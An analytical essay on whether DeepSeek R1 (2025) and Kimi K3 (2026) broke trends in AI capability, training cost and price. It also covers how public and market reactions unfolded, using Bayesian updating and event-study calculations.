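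A capability index also does not measure R1's effect on other laboratories, which may have been its most important contribution. OpenAI had not explained in detail how it trained o1, and in late 2024 it was reasonable to think other companies would need a long time to work this out. DeepSeek published its method along with the weights, so every laboratory with enough chips could try it. R1 may have sped up its competitors more than its own score suggests, although nobody can say how soon they would have found the method themselves.

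### What DeepSeek's cost figures include

The training cost of less than $6 million that R1 became famous for was that of V3, the model R1 was built on. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million H800 GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. This covers the final training run, from pretraining through post-training. It excludes salaries, the cost of buying the chips and, as DeepSeek acknowledged, earlier research and trial runs.

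DeepSeek later reported that the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 cost about $294,000. Taboga notes that this account was peer reviewed. Adding the cost of V3 itself brings the computing behind R1 to $5.87 million, which still excludes the research that led up to it.

The V3 figure is physically plausible. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 operations. Spread over 2.788 million chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. The H800 can do nearly 1,000 trillion at ordinary precision and about twice as many at the lower precision DeepSeek used for much of the work. DeepSeek's chips would have needed to run at a sixth to a third of their maximum speed, which is not unusual.

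The $294,000 figure for R1 is harder to reconcile with Epoch's estimates. Epoch puts R1's total training compute at 4.0 × 10^24 operations, 18% more than V3's, but $294,000 is only 5% of V3's cost. If the extra training cost 18% as much as V3, it came to about $1 million, and the total for V3 and R1 together would still be under $7 million.

In January 2025, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis argued in *DeepSeek Debates* that the $6 million figure left out most of the cost of developing a model. It estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. Both numbers can be right, because the first covers a single training run and the second covers the whole company's equipment. People often made the mistake of comparing the cost of DeepSeek's training run with an American company's entire budget.

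### Whether the training cost was on trend

GPT-4 offers a fairer comparison, because the usual figure for its cost also covers only computing. Taboga cites an estimate of $79 million from Stanford's AI Index, about 14 times the cost of V3. But GPT-4 was an old model by then. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, about 2.3 years before V3 came out, and developers had since learned to get the same ability from much less computing. If the cost of reaching a given level falls to a third each year, GPT-4's level should have cost

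$79 million / 3^2.3 ≈ $6.3 million

by December 2024. V3 cost slightly less than that. At the same rate of decline, the difference is worth just over a month.

The assumptions are too uncertain to justify such a close match. The expected cost would be $9.6 million if efficiency improved by a factor of 2.5 a year, and $3.3 million if it improved by a factor of four. The $79 million is also an outside estimate. In addition, the calculation assumes that V3 was only as good as GPT-4, when it was clearly better. An updated version of V3 from March 2025 scored 136.5 on the ECI, almost 11 points more than GPT-4. V3 was therefore probably ahead of the cost trend, but we can't tell from this calculation by how much.

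In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he wrote had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He guessed that costs were falling by a factor of about four a year. He also judged V3 somewhat weaker than the leading American models, a difference he thought was worth another factor of two in cost. V3 could then cost an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier and still be on trend. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 2.7 × 10^25 operations, which happens to be eight times its estimate for V3, though it labels the Claude figure speculative.

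Amodei had an interest in this conclusion, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and the essay argued for strict export controls. Both of his factors are estimates. If V3 was as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, his factor of two no longer applies, and V3 cost half as much as his trend predicts. With costs falling by a factor of four a year, that would put DeepSeek six months ahead of the trend.

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is the hardest model to reconcile with the claim that V3's cost was on trend. It came out only five months before V3, and the AI Index estimates that it cost $170 million to train, about 30 times as much as V3. Ordinary efficiency gains over five months would explain a factor of less than two. Most of the rest probably comes from Meta's choice of a design that uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, while V3 uses only 37 billion. Llama's cost is therefore a poor guide to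 the least anyone could have spent to reach that level, but it helps explain why DeepSeek's figure looked so extraordinary at the time.

### R1's price

The case that R1 broke the trend is stronger for price. Four months after OpenAI started selling o1-preview, DeepSeek offered similar reasoning for about one twenty-seventh of the output price. If prices fell by two-thirds each year, that drop would have taken three years. R1 was also four to seven times cheaper than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not reason at length.

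Some of the difference probably arose because OpenAI had few competitors in reasoning models and could charge a high margin, and because o1-preview was an early version. Eleven days after R1, OpenAI released o3-mini, which scores 141.0 on the ECI, slightly more than R1, and charged $4.40 per million output tokens, only twice R1's price. OpenAI must have been working on o3-mini before R1 came out, so a cheaper American reasoning model was coming anyway, though DeepSeek may have influenced its price.

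R1's open weights made the low price harder to reverse, since other companies could keep offering the model cheaply even if DeepSeek raised its own price.

DeepSeek's training cost was close to the trend, or perhaps half a year ahead of it, but its price broke the trend for buyers of reasoning models, at least until o3-mini arrived. Kimi K3 broke neither trend, since Moonshot made no comparable claim about training costs and charged prices near those of the leading American models. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* quotes an expert who saw K3 as a risky attempt to shed the image of Chinese models as a cheap alternative.

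### Kimi K3 against three trends

K3's capability is harder to test than R1's because Epoch's table ends in December 2025. K3's score of 155.5 therefore comes from scaling01's preliminary calculation, which applies Epoch's method to later data. That score can be compared with three expectations.

| Expectation | Predicted score in July 2026 | Kimi K3's position |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese records keep rising as they did from R1 to Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (8.8 points a year) | 152.4 | About four months ahead |
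| Moonshot improves on Kimi K2 Thinking at its usual pace (13.8 points a year) | 154.6 | Less than one month ahead |
| Chinese models keep up with the US pace from R1 onwards (14 points a year) | 160.1 | About four months behind |

K3 appears to break the trend modestly in the first row, but the baseline there is weak. Qwen3-Max's score has an error range of 139.8 to 153.2, wide enough to change the trend line's slope substantially. The line also leaves out Chinese models from early 2026, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which had already raised expectations by July.

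The third row shows the opposite. From R1 to K3, the best Chinese score rose by about 11 points a year, while the US frontier rose by about 14. K3 should therefore have slightly disappointed anyone who took R1 as a sign that China would keep pace.

The margin of error for K3's own score also amounts to almost four months, so none of the three comparisons shows a clear break. Trend lines fitted by scaling01 support a similar conclusion. On the ECI, they put Chinese models 6.1 months behind, and K3 was 5.3 months behind, less than a month better than the trend. On the Artificial Analysis Index, K3 was 1.4 months better than the trend.

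scaling01 doubts that K3's unusually large size is a reason to expect a break in the trend, because neither of the earlier changes in trend was related to size, and K3 has less than twice as many parameters as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Only later Chinese releases could show whether K3 had started a faster trend.

### The case that China had caught up

According to Flanders-China, Ryan Fedasiuk wrote in his report on K3, "China has caught up in frontier AI", that the conventional gap of six to eight months had narrowed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". Shen (2026) reported similar views among analysts in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*.

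Fedasiuk had good evidence. K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis Index and did well on tasks close to paid work. Taboga reports that it beat Opus 4.8 on GDPval-AA v2, a test built from real tasks in many occupations. scaling01 placed it at the frontier with Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests how well a model writes fast low-level programs for AI chips. That skill is especially valuable because it speeds up AI research.

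Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, called K3 "a very good model" and said distillation could not explain its performance. If he is right, stopping Chinese laboratories from distilling American models would not by itself restore the old gap.

Fedasiuk's argument compares results from different measures, which weakens it. The conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap is close to CAISI's estimates and Epoch's long-run average, which come from broad sets of tests, while "a matter of weeks" fits the Artificial Analysis Index. On that index, the gap was already small before K3. GLM-5.2 was about five points behind the best closed model in late June, and K3 was three points behind in July. K3 scored 13 points higher than Moonshot's previous model but improved much less on the best earlier Chinese model.

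K3 was months rather than weeks behind on harder tests, scoring lower on FrontierMath than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Other favourable reviewers estimated a gap of several months. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* called K3 a true frontier model but put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, put K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

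The LessWrong essay adds that the months are now "denser" because AI improves more in each one. At the rate before reasoning models, a seven-month lag meant a gap of 3 points on the ECI. At the newer rate of 14 points a year, a five-month lag means a gap of almost 6. A Chinese model can therefore be fewer months behind than its predecessors were but further behind in ability.

### The gap after July 2026

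K3 stayed near the top only briefly. Within days Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place on the Artificial Analysis Index, according to Taboga. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in early September. The Korea Times reported that by mid-September K3 was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Meta and SpaceXAI had both been behind Moonshot in July.

Chinese companies kept releasing models too. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August with better coding, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro reached fourth place in October. Tencent, Alibaba and Z.ai released new flagships in November, and MiniMax followed on 3 December. But when Tom's Hardware compared the two countries in late November, it still used K3.1 Pro to represent China, and that model was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2.

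80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from late 2026, puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. That is close to the average gap since 2023.

| Time | Estimated lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 14 months | Epoch AI's daily count |
| January 2025, at R1's release | 1.5 to 4.3 months | Release dates of o1 and o1-mini |
| End of 2025 | More than 8 months | Time since o3's release |
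| July 2026, at Kimi K3's release | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01's preliminary ECI |
| Late 2026 | About 6.5 months | 80,000 Hours |

The sources differ in method, so small differences between the rows mean little. The lag generally shrank sharply with a strong Chinese release and grew again afterwards. An observer would see China catching up by looking only at January 2025 and July 2026, but would see no progress by looking only at the ends of those years.

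The biggest jump of 2026 may have come from an American model, Fable 5.2. Fable 5 scored 160 on the ECI in June, and Fable 5.2 had raised the record to 174 by November. At 14 points a year, the trend from Fable 5 predicted about 166, so the new record was roughly seven months ahead. Starting from Mythos Preview, which came out in April with an estimated 161, the lead over the trend is closer to four months. Fable 5's score has a margin of error from 158 to 165, so this jump isn't certain either, but it is at least as good a candidate for a trend break as K3.

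The evidence suggests that neither R1 nor K3 was a Chinese break from the trend in capability. R1 quickly followed a break that OpenAI had made, and K3 was about as capable as Moonshot's earlier progress would have predicted.

### The number of suppliers

R1 did increase the number of companies that customers could choose from. Before it, hardly anyone outside China looked to a Chinese company for leading reasoning models. By the end of 2025, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek had models within a point of each other on Epoch's index.

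K3 entered a much more crowded market. In the same month, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max and claimed it was second only to Fable 5, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max*. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were already available. K3 stood out by competing near the top of the market in both ability and price.

Usage data suggest that the change took time. Taboga uses figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that developers use to send requests to many models. In the week of R1's release, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of OpenRouter's tokens. A year later their share was still 62%. By the week after K3's release it had fallen to 23%, although those models' traffic had grown almost fortyfold since January 2025.

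R1 therefore did not move customers away from the big American laboratories in its first year, at least on this marketplace. K3 cannot explain much of the later fall either, since it had been out for only a few days. The shift came during the first half of 2026, when several other Chinese models were available. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so large companies with long contracts have probably moved less. The remaining 77% also includes open models from American companies and models from other countries.

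A new supplier also needs enough chips to serve its customers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of K3's launch because demand was too high, according to The Nightly's *As China advances in AI Trump faces a new test* (2026). Fedasiuk told the paper that if Chinese models kept improving, the race would be about deploying frontier AI rather than building it. On that view, the American advantage in computing power would matter more than China catching up in ability.

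Open weights partly solve this problem because other companies can run the model on their own chips, but that may not last. In October, Fedasiuk (2026) argued in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Six weeks later, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max without its weights, although Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. If more companies follow Alibaba, each new Chinese model will add only one supplier, whose own chips will limit how many customers it can serve.

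## Why releases surprised people and how each one changed expectations

Most of what shocked people on 27 January 2025, when Nvidia's shares plunged, was already public. DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier and published V3's training cost a month earlier, and it had set off a price war in China in May 2024. How surprised people were depended largely on whether they had followed these events.

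### What was public before R1

DeepSeek V2 cost about 1 yuan (14 US cents) per million tokens to run, about a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of an interview with the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Part of the saving came from a new way of storing the text a model has already processed, which needed 5% to 13% of the usual memory.

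Competitors soon cut their prices. ByteDance announced a price of 0.8 yuan per million tokens on 15 May 2024. On 21 May Alibaba cut some prices by up to 97%, and four hours later Baidu made two of its models free. KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* names DeepSeek's V2 as the trigger, and Yicai Global's *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War* lists DeepSeek's parent company first among the companies that cut prices. But *The race to lead China’s AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024), published in Fortune on 22 May, covered the price war without mentioning DeepSeek. China had more than 200 language models by then, so foreign readers had little reason to look beyond the famous companies.

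A few specialists did notice. The chief analyst at SemiAnalysis thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that DeepSeek had hired "inscrutable wizards" and that Chinese models would become as much of a force as Chinese drones and electric cars.

In a July 2024 interview with a Chinese business outlet, Liang answered many of the questions that foreigners were asking six months later. He said DeepSeek had enough money but not enough advanced chips, that it would keep its models open, and that everyone on the V2 team was local, mostly recent graduates and doctoral students. He also explained the fourfold disadvantage in computing power that DeepSeek reported. He estimated that Chinese developers needed twice as much because of weaker model design and training methods, and twice as much again because they got less out of their data.

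ChinaTalk published its translation after R1-Lite-Preview came out that November, but it already called DeepSeek the Chinese lab to watch. Someone ChinaTalk had interviewed in October 2023 looked back, in a comment on the site, on their prediction that China would lag for a while, which they had based partly on China's strict rules for AI models.

DeepSeek (2024) announced R1-Lite-Preview on 20 November, claimed that it matched o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks, and promised to release open models soon. *Reasoning Revealed* reports that it scored 52.5% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 44.6% for o1-preview, though OpenAI's model did better on graduate-level science and practical programming. The specialist press covered the announcement, for instance in The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China*.

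A commenter on the LessWrong post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding* thought nobody should have been surprised. The commenter's rule was to expect a partial Chinese replication of any major Western result within six to twelve months. DeepSeek was faster than that, releasing R1-Lite-Preview about ten weeks after o1-preview.

V3 followed in late December, with a technical report that included the famous cost figure and a warning that the figure excluded earlier research. According to Second Thoughts, the response was muted because the field had moved on to reasoning models, and V3 was not one. Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek founder becomes a guest* reports second-hand that OpenAI put DeepSeek only about six months behind in December.

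Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek* that even China's AI community rarely mentioned the company before December 2024. This is probably an exaggeration, because China's largest technology companies had cut their prices in response to V2. But it suggests that being Chinese or reading Chinese was not enough to anticipate R1.

### From 20 to 27 January 2025

On the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang attended a symposium hosted by Premier Li Qiang, according to ChinaTalk's *China AI Policy Updates*. The invitation must have gone out before then, so at least some Chinese officials had noticed him before R1 made him famous.

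Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, discussed R1's training method, low cost and implications for export controls the day after its release. A week later he admitted that he had completely failed to anticipate how people outside the field would react. He compared this to September 2023, when Huawei shocked Washington by releasing a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip. Thompson hadn't expected that reaction either, because he had known for more than a year that the chip's manufacturer, SMIC, could make such chips.

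By the weekend the story had reached general audiences. On 25 January members of MetaFilter, a general-interest forum, were discussing an article called *How small Chinese AI start-up DeepSeek shocked Silicon Valley* (2025), and one of them wished they understood the technology. On the same day ChinaTalk published an interview with the subtitle "terrible takes can't stand uncorrected", so there was evidently already a lot of commentary that ChinaTalk considered wrong.

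On Monday DeepSeek's app ranked first, above ChatGPT, on Apple's chart of free apps in the United States. It also reached first place in 51 other countries, according to Mok. Clark (2025) wrote in the headline of that day's newsletter, *Import AI 397*, that DeepSeek had made the spread of powerful AI inevitable. Two days later Fortune (2025) introduced readers to Liang, who had kept a low profile until then. According to Stratechery's *The World Discovers DeepSeek*, DeepSeek had been a big story in the technology industry since the holidays, but Wall Street and the mainstream took it up only that week.

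R1 became popular with the public, unlike V3, partly because anyone could try a reasoning model for free and read its reasoning. Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted in *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday*, didn't consider R1 better than o1 or Claude overall. But he thought many people who had only used small free models were now seeing what a reasoning model could do. These people were surprised by AI in general, and might have been just as surprised if OpenAI had made o1 free.

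R1 also had a livelier style than o1, and Second Thoughts suspects that stories of its brilliant answers spread more widely than stories of its dull ones. Thompson thought the biggest reason for the shock was a widespread assumption that China was worse at software, which he considered plainly wrong.

### How attention spread on Bluesky

In *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) examined how 17 groups of users on the social network Bluesky reacted to R1. Six groups were communities interested in AI, including researchers, artists and activists, and the other 11 were academic disciplines. Huynh and colleagues found the users through starter packs, which are themed lists of accounts that Bluesky members share. They recorded who followed whom and searched posts from 1 January to 1 March 2025 for the word "deepseek". They counted a user who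 posted the word as engaged for the next 24 hours.

They then fitted a model from epidemiology, with talking about DeepSeek in place of an infection. In this model, users who have not yet posted start to do so at the rate

β × (number of engaged accounts they follow) + μ

Here β measures how strongly the topic spreads from one account to another, and μ measures direct reactions to outside news. Engaged users lose interest at a rate γ. A group's capacity to keep the discussion going by itself is

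R₀ = (β/γ) × λ

where λ is a number that depends on how the group's members are connected and tends to be higher in densely connected groups. If R₀ is above 1, the discussion can grow through the network. Below 1, it dies out unless more news arrives from outside.

To separate the effects, the researchers estimated μ on 27 January from users who followed nobody already talking about DeepSeek. Compared with a quiet period, μ was 19 times as high for AI researchers and 505 times as high for sociologists and anthropologists. The second ratio is so large mainly because sociologists and anthropologists had hardly mentioned DeepSeek before. Only 2.7% of them posted about it at all, compared with 10.7% of the AI researchers.

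A group could react strongly to the news without the topic spreading well among its members. μ rose by a factor of 77 for computer scientists and 76 for geneticists. But R₀ was 1.46 for the computer scientists and only 0.74 for the geneticists, even though λ was more than twice as high in the geneticists' network. In the model, the difference arises because geneticists who saw a post about DeepSeek rarely wrote one themselves.

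The timing of posts shows most clearly who was surprised. AI researchers, the general AI community, computer scientists and engineers posted slightly more about DeepSeek soon after 20 January, while posting by groups further from AI stayed mostly flat until 27 January. In 10 of the 11 groups with enough data, engagement then peaked between 1.3 and 1.6 days after the start of 27 January. Most of these users apparently reacted to the mainstream news and were little affected by the specialists' earlier posts.

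Huynh and colleagues' sample over-represents prominent accounts, so it may not reflect ordinary Bluesky users. The model also allows for only one outside shock, on 27 January, so it treats the early reaction to R1's release as spread through the network. This makes the R₀ values uncertain, and the study gives no error ranges for them. The week's delay is more reliable because it is visible in the posts.

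### Old news that still moves people

*Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev, 2001) describes a similar delay in the stock market's reaction to news about EntreMed, a small biotechnology company. The journal Nature published results on the company's experimental cancer drugs, and the New York Times reported them at the time on an inside page. More than five months later, on Sunday, 3 May 1998, the Times ran a front-page story about the same results. EntreMed's shares, which had closed at about $12 on Friday, closed at about $52 on Monday and were still above $30 three weeks later.

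Paul Tetlock (2011) tested the idea on many companies in *All the News That's Fit to Reprint*. He measured how stale a story was by how much of its wording overlapped with the previous ten stories about the same company. Share prices moved less on stale stories than on fresh ones, but part of the movement on stale stories tended to reverse over the following week, which suggests that some investors had mistaken old information for new.

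The reaction to V3's training cost fits this research well. DeepSeek had published the figure in December with a clear explanation of what it covered, but in January people treated it as a revelation. They reacted the same way to DeepSeek's young team and its shortage of chips, which Liang had described six months earlier.

But the week also produced new evidence, and EntreMed's investors had nothing comparable in May 1998. The App Store ranking showed that a Chinese chatbot could win over ordinary users abroad, which no technical report could have proved. Outsiders had tested R1 and mostly found it slightly weaker than o1 but better than everyone else's models. Other companies were selling access to R1 at about a thirtieth of o1's price, and they had no obvious reason to do so at a loss, so R1 was probably cheap to run.

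Some of the new evidence was easy to overinterpret, however. A top ranking measures a burst of downloads, and AI researchers and investors who met in China on 26 January had not seen software developers move to DeepSeek in large numbers. According to a summary of the meeting translated by Schneider and colleagues, the participants thought Claude was still better for building agents.

### What people expected after R1

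The phrase "DeepSeek moment" caught on almost immediately. On 29 January, Asia Society's *The DeepSeek Moment* (2025) introduced a series of webinars. The phrase soon became a label for any cheap, open Chinese model that seemed to threaten the American lead. In July 2025, Nature ran a headline calling Kimi K2 "another DeepSeek moment". Kimi K2 wasn't one in capability, at least, because the Chinese lag on Epoch's index grew for the rest of the year.

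Many people expected the next shock to come from DeepSeek. In February 2025 Reuters reported that the company had planned to release R1's successor, R2, in early May but now wanted to release it sooner. R2 did not appear that year. In late January, Siegler (2026) wrote in *DeepSought* that DeepSeek might have folded R2 into V4, which he expected "in a matter of weeks". V4 came out about three months later. Siegler had relied on press reports and on new models that Alibaba and Moonshot had just released, which he took as an attempt to release before DeepSeek did.

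These rumours may have described DeepSeek's plans correctly at the time, but they kept attention on the company that had caused the last surprise while Moonshot overtook it, at least in CAISI's tests of Kimi K2 Thinking. When an expected model fails to appear, that is weak evidence that the laboratory is progressing more slowly than people thought. Such evidence rarely changes anyone's mind because it doesn't become news on any particular day.

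A year after R1, Siegler called the DeepSeek moment "more of a hiccup", and DeepSeek's app had dropped out of the top 500 in the US App Store. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the West had massively overreacted and that Chinese labs were still six months behind the frontier. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, called the idea that China was lagging a "fairy tale".

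V4 had its clearest effect on prices when it finally came out in April 2026. eWeek's *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China's AI Rivals to Slash Prices* describes another round of cuts, including one of 99% by Xiaomi. Some companies combined lower prices with subscriptions to protect their income. V2 had set off similar cuts two years earlier, and by the time V4 came out, a cheap model from DeepSeek was hardly a surprise.

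The public seems to have paid little attention to V4. Huynh and colleagues also counted Bluesky posts mentioning five families of AI models up to August 2026. R1's launch produced the highest peak for any family, and mentions of DeepSeek never came close to it again, even in the months around V4's release. V4 may have attracted little interest because it was roughly what people expected, a cheap open model some months behind the frontier. But Bluesky's users may also have stopped caring about DeepSeek.

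| When | Whose view | Lag behind the US |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | A common view in China, according to Liang | One to two years |
| Before R1 | Outsiders, as participants in the January 2025 meeting recalled | Two years |
| 26 January 2025 | The same participants, about China's actual position | Three to nine months |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | Six months |
| July 2026, before Kimi K3 | US AI leaders and policymakers, according to Axios | Six to 12 months |
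| July 2026, just after Kimi K3 | Axios | America's "commanding lead" is gone |

If the participants remembered correctly, R1 corrected an error. The two-year lag people had believed in was well above even the 14-month peak of May 2024. After a shock like R1, people may exaggerate how wrong everyone had been, but Liang mentioned a similar figure before the release. From January 2025 until Kimi K3, the estimates stayed fairly close to the measured average of seven months.

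The tone then changed within about a day of K3's release, compared with a week for R1. Axios wrote that the model had "reset the AI race overnight" and quoted the analyst Kim Isenberg as saying the entire game had changed. It also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were about to release GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, which could restore some of their lead, but said China would still have shown it could close the gap quickly.

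### How much one release should change an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard method for combining old beliefs with new evidence, gives a rough idea of how strongly people should have reacted. If the errors follow a bell curve, the new estimate is

old estimate + w × (observation − old estimate)

where w is the weight the observation deserves:

w = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the uncertainty of the old estimate, e is the error of the observation, and both are standard deviations.

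Suppose an observer believes the lag is seven months, give or take two, and R1 then suggests a lag of only 1.5 months. If that observation has an error of three months, because R1 was a new kind of model with few comparable tests, its weight is 2²/(2² + 3²), or 0.31. The new estimate is 7 − 0.31 × (7 − 1.5), or about 5.3 months.

For K3, the observation is 5.3 months. With an assumed error of 1.5 months, its weight is 4/(4 + 2.25), or 0.64, so an observer who again starts from seven months ends up at about 5.9. K3's result gets twice the weight of R1's but changes the estimate less because it is closer to the observer's starting estimate.

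Forecasters over-react when they revise an estimate more than this calculation justifies, and under-react when they revise it less. Someone who concluded from R1 that the lag was now 1.5 months over-reacted by almost four months, while someone who kept an estimate of seven months under-reacted by 1.7 months.

A large change of mind is not necessarily an over-reaction, though. An outsider in January 2025 might have believed in a lag of 24 months, give or take six. The weight of R1's result would be 36/(36 + 9), or 0.8, and the new estimate would be six months. This person would have been right to cut their estimate by 18 months, since they had missed everything DeepSeek published in 2024. If their uncertainty had been three months instead of six, they should have lowered it only to about 13 months.

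People can also change their estimates too much by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose the first observer, who started at seven months, reads ten articles about R1 that all rely on the same test results. If they treat the articles as ten independent observations, the apparent error shrinks from three months to 0.95, and their estimate falls to 2.5 months instead of 5.3. Tetlock's investors seem to have made this kind of mistake. New tests by other people justify a larger change, but only to the extent that the tests' errors are independent.

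The timing of people's checks also introduces a bias, because most people look at the backward-looking lag just after a strong Chinese release. Suppose the lag is typically two months below its average at such times. K3's 5.3 months would then correspond to an average lag of 7.3 months, and the observer's estimate should rise slightly, to 7.2. On that assumption, K3 was no reason to think that China was catching up.

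### Whether people learned to watch or to expect shocks

Journalists and the British and American testing institutes responded quickly to K3, which suggests that people had learned to watch Chinese labs. The belief that China was six to 12 months behind was also far better informed than the 2024 figure of two years. The lower end of that range is close to the late-2026 estimate of six and a half months.

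The content of that response suggests they had also learned to expect shocks. Fedasiuk declared that China had caught up, and even people who followed the benchmarks closely overrated K3 at first. People who remembered missing R1 may have thought it more embarrassing to dismiss K3 than to overrate it.

V4 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, yet it caused no alarm comparable to that over R1 and K3. This is evidence against a general habit of over-reading Chinese releases. R1 and K3 each took a first place that anyone could understand, R1 in the App Store and K3 in Arena's ranking for front-end coding. A first place makes a good headline whatever the margin, and it doesn't reflect the tests on which the model did badly.

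Observers have probably become quicker to notice Chinese models without becoming much better at judging them in the first few days. This conclusion rests on only three well-known releases, and K3 deserved more attention than V4 because it was stronger relative to its rivals. The next strong Chinese release will be a useful test. If people have learned to allow for the excitement of launch day, their first estimates of the lag should be too long about as often as too short.

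## How financial markets reacted

On Monday, 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, losing about $590 billion in market value. KrASIA's *DeepSeek’s open-source AI roils markets, sending tech stocks into a tailspin* calls this the largest one-day loss in the history of the US stock market. Kimi K3 came out during another fall in technology shares in July 2026. Share prices depend on expected earnings, so these movements can show how much a release changed investors' expectations for particular companies, but they also reflect other events on the same days.

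### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to separate one piece of news from the rest. They choose an event window, the days around the news over which they measure price changes, and estimate how a share would normally have moved on those days. The difference is the abnormal return:

AR = R − (α + βR_m)

R is the share's actual return (its percentage price change), and R_m is the return of a market index. β (beta) is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, so a share with a β of 2 tends to fall 2% when the market falls 1%. α (alpha) is the share's average return when the market does not move.

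Researchers estimate α and β from an earlier period. *The Price of Permission* (2026), a study of companies that became eligible for certain stock indexes, uses the trading days from 250 to 30 days before the event. The gap before the event helps keep early rumours out of the estimate. If the event window lasts several days, researchers add up the daily abnormal returns to get a cumulative abnormal return.

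On 27 January 2025 the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 3.0%. With an assumed β of 1.7 and α of 0, Nvidia would normally have fallen 5.1%. Its abnormal return was therefore

−17.0 − (1.7 × −3.0) = −11.9%

A different β would not change the estimated abnormal return much, since a β of 1.3 gives −13.1% and a β of 2.2 gives −10.4%. If Nvidia's daily abnormal returns usually had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, this was a fall of almost five standard deviations, which is too large to put down to chance.

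However, the Nasdaq 100 includes Nvidia. If Nvidia made up 8% of the index, its fall accounted for about 1.4 percentage points of the index's 3.0% decline, and the other companies fell only 1.8% on average. Measured against those companies, with the same β, Nvidia's abnormal return was about −14.0%.

A related problem, which is harder to fix, is that subtracting the index's fall removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure, because R1 also pushed down other technology companies in the index. The −11.9% shows how much worse Nvidia did than would be expected from the index's fall, which is less than R1's whole effect on Nvidia.

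### R1 and Kimi K3 compared

In October 2026, Taboga compared the reactions to R1 and K3 using price changes that he did not adjust for the market's overall movement. He measured R1's effect from the close of trading on 24 January 2025 to the close on 27 January, and K3's from 15 to 17 July 2026.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
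| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |

The two main US indexes fell by almost the same amount in both windows, but the biggest losers were different. Taboga therefore views R1 as news about how much computing AI needs, and K3 as news of one more supplier at existing prices.

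Investors' explanations in January 2025 support his account of R1. Vey-Sern Ling of the bank Union Bancaire Privée, quoted by Fortune (2025), said R1 could "potentially derail the investment case for the entire AI supply chain". Morningstar's *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption* reports that shares in ASML, BE Semiconductor and ASM International, all European makers of chipmaking equipment, fell 7% to 12%. Morningstar analyst Javier Correonero said the case for such shares had been that more spending led to better models. Shares in utilities, which investors had expected to sell more electricity to data centres, also fell, according to Hansen and Alpert (2025) in *AI Stock Rout*.

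The evidence for Taboga's account of K3 is weaker. Zhipu and MiniMax only listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so nobody can tell whether their shares would have fallen as much after R1. The most striking contrast in the table therefore partly reflects which companies were publicly traded at the time. Taboga stresses that Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, which also develop models but earn most of their money elsewhere, lost little or gained. Comparing them with Zhipu and MiniMax is fairer because it uses the same days, though it involves only five companies.

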